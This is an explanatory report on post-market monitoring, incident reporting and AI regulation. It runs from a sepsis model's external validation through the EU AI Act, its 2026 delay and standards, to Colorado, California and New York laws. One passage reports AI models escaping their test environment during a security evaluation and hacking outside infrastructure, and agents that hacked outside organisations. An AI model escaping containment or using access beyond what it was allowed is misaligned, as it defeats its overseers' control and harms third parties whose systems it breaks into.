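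The clinic can shorten the delay by checking a running 30-day total every morning, although more frequent checks also mean more false alarms. It can't eliminate the delay, because the errors are rare and the audit is small, so evidence accumulates slowly whatever statistical method is used. A monthly audit can show that the product has become worse, but if a failure could kill someone, patients need another safeguard in the meantime.

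### A sepsis model in American hospitals

The best-known case of a deployed medical model performing far worse than its developer had reported is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is a large American supplier of hospital record software, and hundreds of hospitals used its model, which repeatedly scored patients for their risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

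Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Doctors had also caught many of the sepsis cases themselves, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Tuning can change the threshold, which trades missed patients against false alarms, but it doesn't improve how the model ranks patients by risk. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures and 50% for random guessing. Epic has since released a new version, so these numbers describe an older one. It took outside researchers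 with access to outcomes to reveal the lower figure, years after hospitals had begun to use the model.

A different problem at the same hospital came to light much faster. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed the mix of patients and caused many spurious alerts. Staff notice excess alerts within days, but no one on a ward can see that the model is giving no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases.

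### From alert to withdrawal

An alert is useful only if the company and the clinic have already agreed how to respond to it. They should write that plan down before release, when nobody is yet defending a decision to keep the product running. The plan for the message sorter might look like this.

| Alert | Who answers | First step | If the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily flags outside 160 to 240 | Nurse in charge, within minutes | Check whether the tool is working | Switch the inbox to "not sorted" |
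| Messages from one patient group outside their usual range | Company's analyst, next working day | Audit extra messages from that group | Stop sorting that group's messages; nurses read them all |
| Eleven misses in a month's audit | Clinic's medical lead and company's safety lead, same day | Flag at a lower level of suspicion; double the audit | Return to the previous version, or withdraw the tool |
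| Serious harm after a missed message | The same two people, at once | Switch to "not sorted"; save the model, settings and logs | Report it and find the cause |

Returning to the previous version (a rollback) works only if the new version caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the old version will do no better and may do worse. With the log of model versions, an engineer can run last month's messages through both versions and compare the results, provided the company has kept the old version in working order.

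Whoever answers the alert also needs the authority to act on it. If the safety lead has to persuade a sales director before withdrawing the tool, the response time in the plan can't be relied on. Once the tool is withdrawn, staff have to read the unsorted messages, so a clinic that has cut those staff since buying the tool may no longer be able to switch it off.

### What the AI Act requires after sale

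The European Commission's *Article 72* page describes the duty of post-market monitoring for providers of high-risk systems. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies with the EU AI Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider may scale the monitoring in proportion to the risks.

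Because the company must collect data "actively", it cannot just wait for complaints, which would repeat the failure of early medical device reporting. The clinic holds the most useful data, including the audit results, but the article says only that the data "may be provided by deployers". Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. A careful company would state in the instructions that the clinic must send its audit counts every month, since a vague request will produce imprecise data.

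The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. A common template was originally going to be mandatory, but the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 made it voluntary so that providers could tailor the plan to their own organisation. This is reasonable, since a message sorter and a lift need very different plans, but it will also make it harder for an inspector to recognise a weak plan.

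Readers of the amended Act disagree about when the duty begins. The amendment postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the articles on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, concludes in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives later dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later dates are more plausible, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were among those postponed, and a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply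 yet.

The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. This test is awkward for monitoring because a system's performance can worsen without any change to its design. A message sorter first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, even as its patients grew older and its misses increased.

### Reporting serious incidents

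The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if a malfunction or other event in an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

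A missed message harms a patient only indirectly, because the tool gives no treatment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes an almost identical example, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Serious harm includes any condition that requires a stay in hospital. If a patient's appendix bursts while their message is in the routine pile, the company would probably have to report the incident.

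Under the draft guidance, the clinic should inform the company within 24 hours. If the company doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the clinic takes over the company's reporting duties. The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened the draft to comments on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. If the sorter is legally a medical device, the AI Act requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the burst appendix falls under medical device law.

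After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article does not require it to wait for their permission. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as possible alterations. This rule can conflict with the duty to protect other patients, since lowering the tool's threshold is a configuration change. The provider can avoid most of the conflict by switching the inbox to "not sorted", which leaves the model unchanged, and saving a copy of everything before making repairs.

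All the deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, which may never happen. If about seven patients a year suffered serious harm after a missed message, as the failure analysis supposed, an audit of one message in ten would find fewer than one of these cases a year on average. The rest would surface only if a family complained or a hospital doctor asked why nobody had answered. Under Article 73 alone, a provider that searched less for incidents would have fewer to report. Article 72 has to make up for this, and if a provider has no incidents to report, an inspector should ask how it searched for them.

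Both articles assume that the system is on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) quotes senior Commission officials as saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked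 outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

### What a complete log can leave out

Even a complete log may not show an investigator whether a nurse could have prevented the harm. Suppose the log contains three entries: the tool marked the message as routine at 14:02, an automatic reply went out at 14:07, and a nurse was logged in throughout. A digital seal proves that nobody has altered the log, but the investigator still can't tell whether the nurse had permission to change the label or could have reached the message in time. If 40 other messages were ahead of it in the queue and each took 30 seconds, the nurse would have opened it at 14:22, 15 minutes after the reply.

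Janssen generalises this point, arguing that an ordinary log of actions is not enough to establish a legal finding about particular events. The record must also assign the events to the relevant legal categories, for instance by marking a piece of data as protected, and include the relationship that determines the answer. For example, whether a person could intervene depends on whether they had the authority and enough time when the decision was made. For the message sorter, that means recording each nurse's permissions, the length of the queue, and when each label appeared and took effect.

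The argument is sound but close to true by definition, since nobody can learn a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. In practice an investigator could also combine the log with the staff rota and the list of permissions. It would take an experiment to find out how often ordinary logs leave such questions open. Janssen has designed one, in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from increasingly detailed records, but has not reported results. Janssen also accepts that a more detailed record can be false or incomplete, and that the method doesn't extend to questions such as whether a system is fair.

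*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Its reason is that many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. Janssen argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and that Article 14, on human oversight, is the stronger legal basis for demanding more.

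The wording of Article 12 favours the cautious reading. It requires a record of the people involved only for biometric identification, so the drafters evidently considered requiring one elsewhere and decided against it. But logs must also cover events relevant to identifying risks. A provider whose own failure analysis lists "nurse approves without reading" as a hazard will struggle to explain why its log doesn't record how long the message was open.

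## What does European Union law require, and from when?

Under the EU AI Act, the duties of risk management, human oversight, logging and post-sale monitoring fall on providers of high-risk systems, not on AI developers in general. Most of these duties start in December 2027 or later. A developer therefore has to find out whether its product is high-risk and under which part of the Act, because that determines the starting date and who checks compliance.

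### How the Act turns a practice into a duty

Article 6 of the Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The second is when the system is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit and some police work.

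A high-risk system must meet the Act's technical requirements, including those on risk management, logs and human oversight. Its provider must also run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and documenting products, handling risks and incidents, and assigning responsibility. An inspector can therefore ask for the failure analysis of the version on sale and for the procedure that produces one for every new version.

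Before selling the system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself. According to the European Union's amending regulation, only biometric systems among these uses currently involve outside assessors, called notified bodies. A company can therefore sell hiring software without any outsider having read its failure analysis. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, with the AI requirements added.

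Market surveillance authorities in the member states check products after sale. They can demand documents, order corrections and take a product off the market. A provider that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, the limits are €35 million and 7%.

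For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. In July 2026 the EU extended this rule, for breaches of the high-risk duties, to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. If the message sorter's provider is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million.

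The amendment also requires some companies to pass on what they know about failure modes. Suppose a firm sells a general text sorter to hotels, and a software company adapts it to sort patients' messages. The software company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original firm must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original firm has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Most sellers of general tools will probably add that sentence to their terms. A separate rule requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the provider needs. Breaches of either rule can now lead to a fine.

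### Products outside the high-risk rules

Most AI products are not high-risk. The Act does not require a failure analysis of the hotel's text sorter, for example, even if it works poorly. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and private use.

A system with a listed use can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider judges this itself, but must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasons. The July amendment shortened the registration form.

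Cars and aircraft fall under their own safety laws, which are supposed to incorporate the AI requirements eventually. The amendment moved machinery into this group. The Commission must write matching rules into machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The maker of a factory robot will therefore have similar duties under machinery law.

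### The timetable after July 2026

The EU originally planned to apply the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
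| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

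The European Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May as the adoption date.

The ban that started on 2 December 2026 already requires a narrow form of failure analysis and monitoring. It covers image generators designed to make the forbidden material, and also any generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it, unless the provider of that generator has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must take account of foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or hears about. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore has to work out how users might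 get round its filters and have some way of finding out when they do. These duties apply even if the generator is not high-risk, and breaches are subject to the higher level of fines.

### Which date applies to the message sorter?

Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The message sorter probably falls into this category because it decides which patients staff answer first, and some of those patients are having strokes. The company could argue that an urgent-care service is not an emergency service, or that sorting an inbox is a narrow procedural task. The second argument is weak because a patient whose message the tool wrongly marks as routine may wait for hours, and the company's own failure analysis gives this error the highest severity.

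The tool may also be a medical device. Under EU law this depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose, and software that helps clinicians decide whom to treat urgently is likely to qualify. Most such software needs a notified body's approval, which would also make the tool high-risk by the product route.

| | Listed use only | Medical device only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it | The company | A notified body | A notified body |
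| High-risk rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

If the tool qualifies by both routes, the amendment requires the company to follow the medical device procedure but does not specify which date applies. Read literally, the December 2027 date covers every system with a listed use, including those that are also regulated products. A company could argue that it makes little sense to apply the AI requirements to its tool eight months before they apply to other medical devices, but planning for December 2027 would be safer.

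The Act's duties for medical device makers could also be reduced. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can limit the Act's duties in those cases. Until then, device makers cannot know exactly which requirements they will have to meet.

Under the amendment, AI used solely for things like convenience or service efficiency is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. Calling the tool an efficiency product would therefore not stop it from being a safety component.

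The date matters less to a company already selling the tool, because the Act largely exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment, the exemption covers a whole "type and model". If the company lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to hundreds of clinics without meeting the high-risk rules. If public authorities are the intended users, the exemption ends in August 2030.

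### What a harmonised standard does

The Act requires providers to make oversight effective but doesn't specify details such as how many messages a nurse must read. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in these details. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply.

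Suppose an inspector doubts that reading a tenth of the routine messages is enough. If the company had followed a cited standard that recommended this method for this kind of risk, the inspector would have to show why the method fell short. Without such a standard, the company has to justify the figure. Standards are voluntary, so a company may use another method if it can show that the method meets the Act.

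In May 2023, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging and human oversight, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect through citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. A week later it was still the only one. The drafts on risk management, logging and human oversight had gone out for comment only that year, so citation by December would have been remarkably quick.

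EN 18286 tells a provider how to set up, run and maintain its quality management system, including documentation and control over a product's whole life. The Commission's request for the standard included processes for monitoring products after sale, so monitoring is the only one of the three practices that a cited standard already addresses directly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything", because a company can have excellent procedures for approving a failure analysis and still approve a bad one. The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a standard covers, so following EN 18286 gives the message sorter's provider no presumption that its risk management, logs or oversight are adequate.

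EN 18286 also does not help a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws, such as those on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only when the manufacturer has also followed standards, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is not one of those requirements because the Act deals with it in a separate section.

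Companies cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those requirements.

### Who writes the standards?

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards. Its members, who come from industry, academia and other groups, make decisions that legislators left open. For example, the draft on risk management lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

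In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee. The Ombudsman's summary of the complaint says the Commission had not made the standards bodies publish who sat on the committee or whose interests those members represented. Minutes were not public either, and the complainant said big technology companies prevailed.

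The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the page that carries the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to ensure that the process becomes more open, though such a request is not binding.

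The request for more openness is reasonable. Companies know most about how their products fail, so a committee without them would write poor standards, but they also benefit if the standard is easy to meet. If outsiders can see who proposed a clause and who objected, they can judge whether a weak requirement reflects technical limits or commercial interests. More openness might slow the work, though, and the standards are already late.

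### Was the delay justified?

In the amending regulation, the EU attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that had not yet set up authorities or arrangements for assessment. It argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. A company that built its oversight controls in 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standard came out.

The argument is stronger for regulated products than for the listed uses. Without standards, a toy maker loses the option of assessing its own product, and a device maker needs a notified body that is ready to judge AI. A company that sells hiring software can assess itself with or without standards. If there are none, it may not know whether the authorities will accept its work, but it can still do the work, because listing failure modes and counting missed messages don't require a European standard.

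The delay means that the people the Act was meant to protect have to wait. A clinic whose tool misses 730 urgent messages a year will miss about 970 in the 16 months between the old date and the new one. The high-risk rules would have required the company to look for these misses and give the clinic a workable way to catch them, though they would not have prevented every miss.

The delay also benefits companies that waited. Those that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their competitors could keep, and will reasonably wonder whether the next deadline will be postponed too. The exemption for older systems makes this worse, because each extra month lets more products onto the market before the rules start. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve exempt products. If monitoring shows that the message sorter misses too many older patients, a thorough redesign could bring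 the tool under all the high-risk rules, which the company would avoid by leaving the fault in place.

A better compromise would have been to postpone the duties that depend on standards and outside assessors, and to start simpler ones, such as keeping logs and a written risk analysis, on time. The EU could also have set a fixed end date for the exemption of all older systems, as it did for those intended for public authorities.

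The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late a third time. The Commission could then issue its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies not to use the extra time to wait, because the duties have not changed and take considerable time to prepare for.

Compliance may cost less than one might expect from the argument over delay. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. If the message sorter's provider has 50 clinics as customers, the higher figure comes to about €800 per clinic.

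But an estimate per system is a poor guide to costs that grow with the number of customers. A nurse who reads a tenth of the routine messages spends an hour and a half a day on it. At an assumed €40 an hour, that costs each clinic €21,900 a year, or about €1.1 million across all 50. The paperwork is cheap compared with the staff who do the overseeing, so a provider that wants to save its customers money will be tempted to specify less oversight.

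### General-purpose models

The postponement did not affect companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. The model makers' duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the basic duties, which are to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

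Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

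These duties resemble failure-mode analysis and monitoring, but none is equivalent to the article on human oversight, which applies to finished high-risk systems. As a result, the company that trained the model used in a hiring tool may already have to assess the model's risks, while the company that sells the tool, and knows how employers use it, has until December 2027 to comply.

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Instead, the Commission refers providers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. Those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

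One part of the Code deals with a problem that Rismani and colleagues found in their interviews, where the people who assessed risks often couldn't make product teams change anything. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities and describe them in its safety framework:

- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company handles risk, for example through a committee of the board.
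- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks of a particular model, usually the job of the executives who develop and release it.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping those executives and checking on them, for example through a chief risk officer.
- **Risk assurance:** telling the board whether all this works, for example through internal auditors.

The Code also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The requirement for resources may matter most, because an auditor who can't get time on the company's computers can't repeat a safety test. It is also easier to verify than a healthy attitude to risk. The Commission's report offers a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

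The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is an early test of these powers.

The July amendment also put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained the underlying model. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, seal records and order a company to explain how a system works. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

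Regulated products are an exception. If the firm that trained the model sold its own message sorter as a medical device, national authorities would supervise the sorter and the AI Office would supervise the model. An error from the model's training that harmed a patient would then concern both.

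## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal law like the EU AI Act, so most general duties come from the states. Colorado dropped broad duties for ordinary AI products before they took effect. California, New York and Illinois imposed new duties on the few companies that train the most powerful models.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring, lending or health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if, among other things, it ran a risk-management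 programme, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system every year.

This came close to requiring all three practices, but only for failures that amounted to discrimination. If the message sorter missed strokes equally often in every group of patients, those misses would not have counted.

The duties were due to start in February 2026, then were postponed to June. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

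| | 2024 act (never applied) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None stated |
| Analysis before use | Deployer's risk-management programme and impact assessment | None; developer discloses known limitations and risks |
| Monitoring | Deployer's yearly review; reports of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Developer supplies monitoring instructions and notice of material updates |
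| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Defence for following a recognised risk framework | Yes, if the company also looks for violations and corrects them | None |

The new act covers tools whose output is more than a trivial factor in a "consequential decision" and affects its outcome. The message sorter would be almost entirely exempt. The act exempts most decisions by Colorado clinics that fall under the federal health privacy law, along with the companies that serve them and medical devices that the FDA oversees. The clinic would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

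A company that sells hiring software must give each employer a statement of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also keep records for three years.

The new act's disclosure duty is weak because it covers only "known" problems. A developer that has never tested its tool on older applicants knows of no problem with them and has nothing to disclose. The 2024 act also covered reasonably foreseeable risks, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by not testing. The new act also doesn't require employers to follow the monitoring instructions they receive, whereas the EU AI Act requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions.

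The law firm Goodwin expects many companies to keep the abandoned measures anyway. Its *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that developers and deployers remain exposed to discrimination claims, can't shift that exposure by contract, and will want evidence that they took care. This is plausible for measures against discrimination, but the risk of such claims gives a company little reason to look for errors that affect everyone equally.

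### Human review on request

The new act is most precise about human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations and main factors.

That describes the reviewer more strictly than most laws do, but the review happens only after an adverse decision, and only if the person asks for it. It therefore gives individuals a remedy without supervising the system. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 1,800 of 2,000 applicants, 90 of them wrongly. If 2% of rejected applicants request a review, and those wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the others, the employer reviews 36 cases, including about two of the 90 mistakes.

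The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is "commercially reasonable", including the size of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and the cost of the review. The deployer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing.

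Under the draft, the reviewer should also, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, and automated decision-making tools may not assist. The deployer must answer within 45 days and keep a written justification. These are sensible precautions against the rubber-stamping that Green described.

One of the draft's examples is less demanding. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that tells reviewers to consider primary evidence. Such a review would also miss any case in which the software worked as designed but the threshold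 was wrong.

Business groups object that the rules go too far. After the department issued a revised draft on 6 October, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This omits the statute's requirements on evidence and on not defaulting to the output.

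Crenshaw's other main objection is stronger. Under the revised draft, the state presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision agreed with it. This also covers a careful recruiter who reaches the same answer independently. But an investigator can't observe why a recruiter agreed, and the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Having recruiters record their own judgement before they see the tool's score would give the employer good evidence of this, and may also improve the recruiters' decisions.

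### Why Colorado changed course

When Polis signed the 2024 act, he warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), which also describes extensive opposition from industry. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new law, also came to think the old one had gone too far. "It was pretty aggressive", he said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), adding that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

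The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sees the change as a loss of protection. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the legislature removed: the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that many likely users of these tools are exempt. Goodwin, by contrast, says the new law reaches further into finance and health care. Each is partly right, because the new law drops the old exemption for banks but still exempts health-care providers for most of what a clinic does.

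The legislature abolished the impact assessment, although the complaint about complexity was only a reason to simplify it. The assessment was the part of the old law that would have made deployers look for problems before anyone was harmed.

Enforcement is uncertain too. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The court's order, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, bars him from even starting an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session and violations that occur during the pause. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

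Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act. Until 2030, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct a violation before bringing a case, if he thinks it can be corrected. According to Crenshaw, he has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 but treat human involvement very differently. They apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business that properly involves a person is outside the rules.

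The test of human involvement has three parts. The person must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently based on that review. A recruiter who rejects everyone the tool ranks low without reading their applications fails the second part, but one who reads every application can pass even if they agree with the tool each time.

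This test is better than only checking whether a person was present, but it covers what reviewers do, not how many errors they catch. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often overruled a biased adviser and still discriminated, and a business with reviewers like these could meet all three parts of the test.

If software ranks job applicants and a recruiter then studies the applications and decides, California's rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply, because a person is involved. Colorado's act probably would, because the ranking affects who gets the job. It also covers organisations of any size, including non-profits, while California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

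When California's rules apply, the business must tell people in advance that it will use the system. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this second duty if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exemption therefore needs evidence that its tool works, which gives the employer a modest incentive to test it.

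### Laws for the most powerful models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest model duties. SB 53's main obligations apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models against theft, and respond to incidents. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Companies must describe how far they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

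*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 the act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%.

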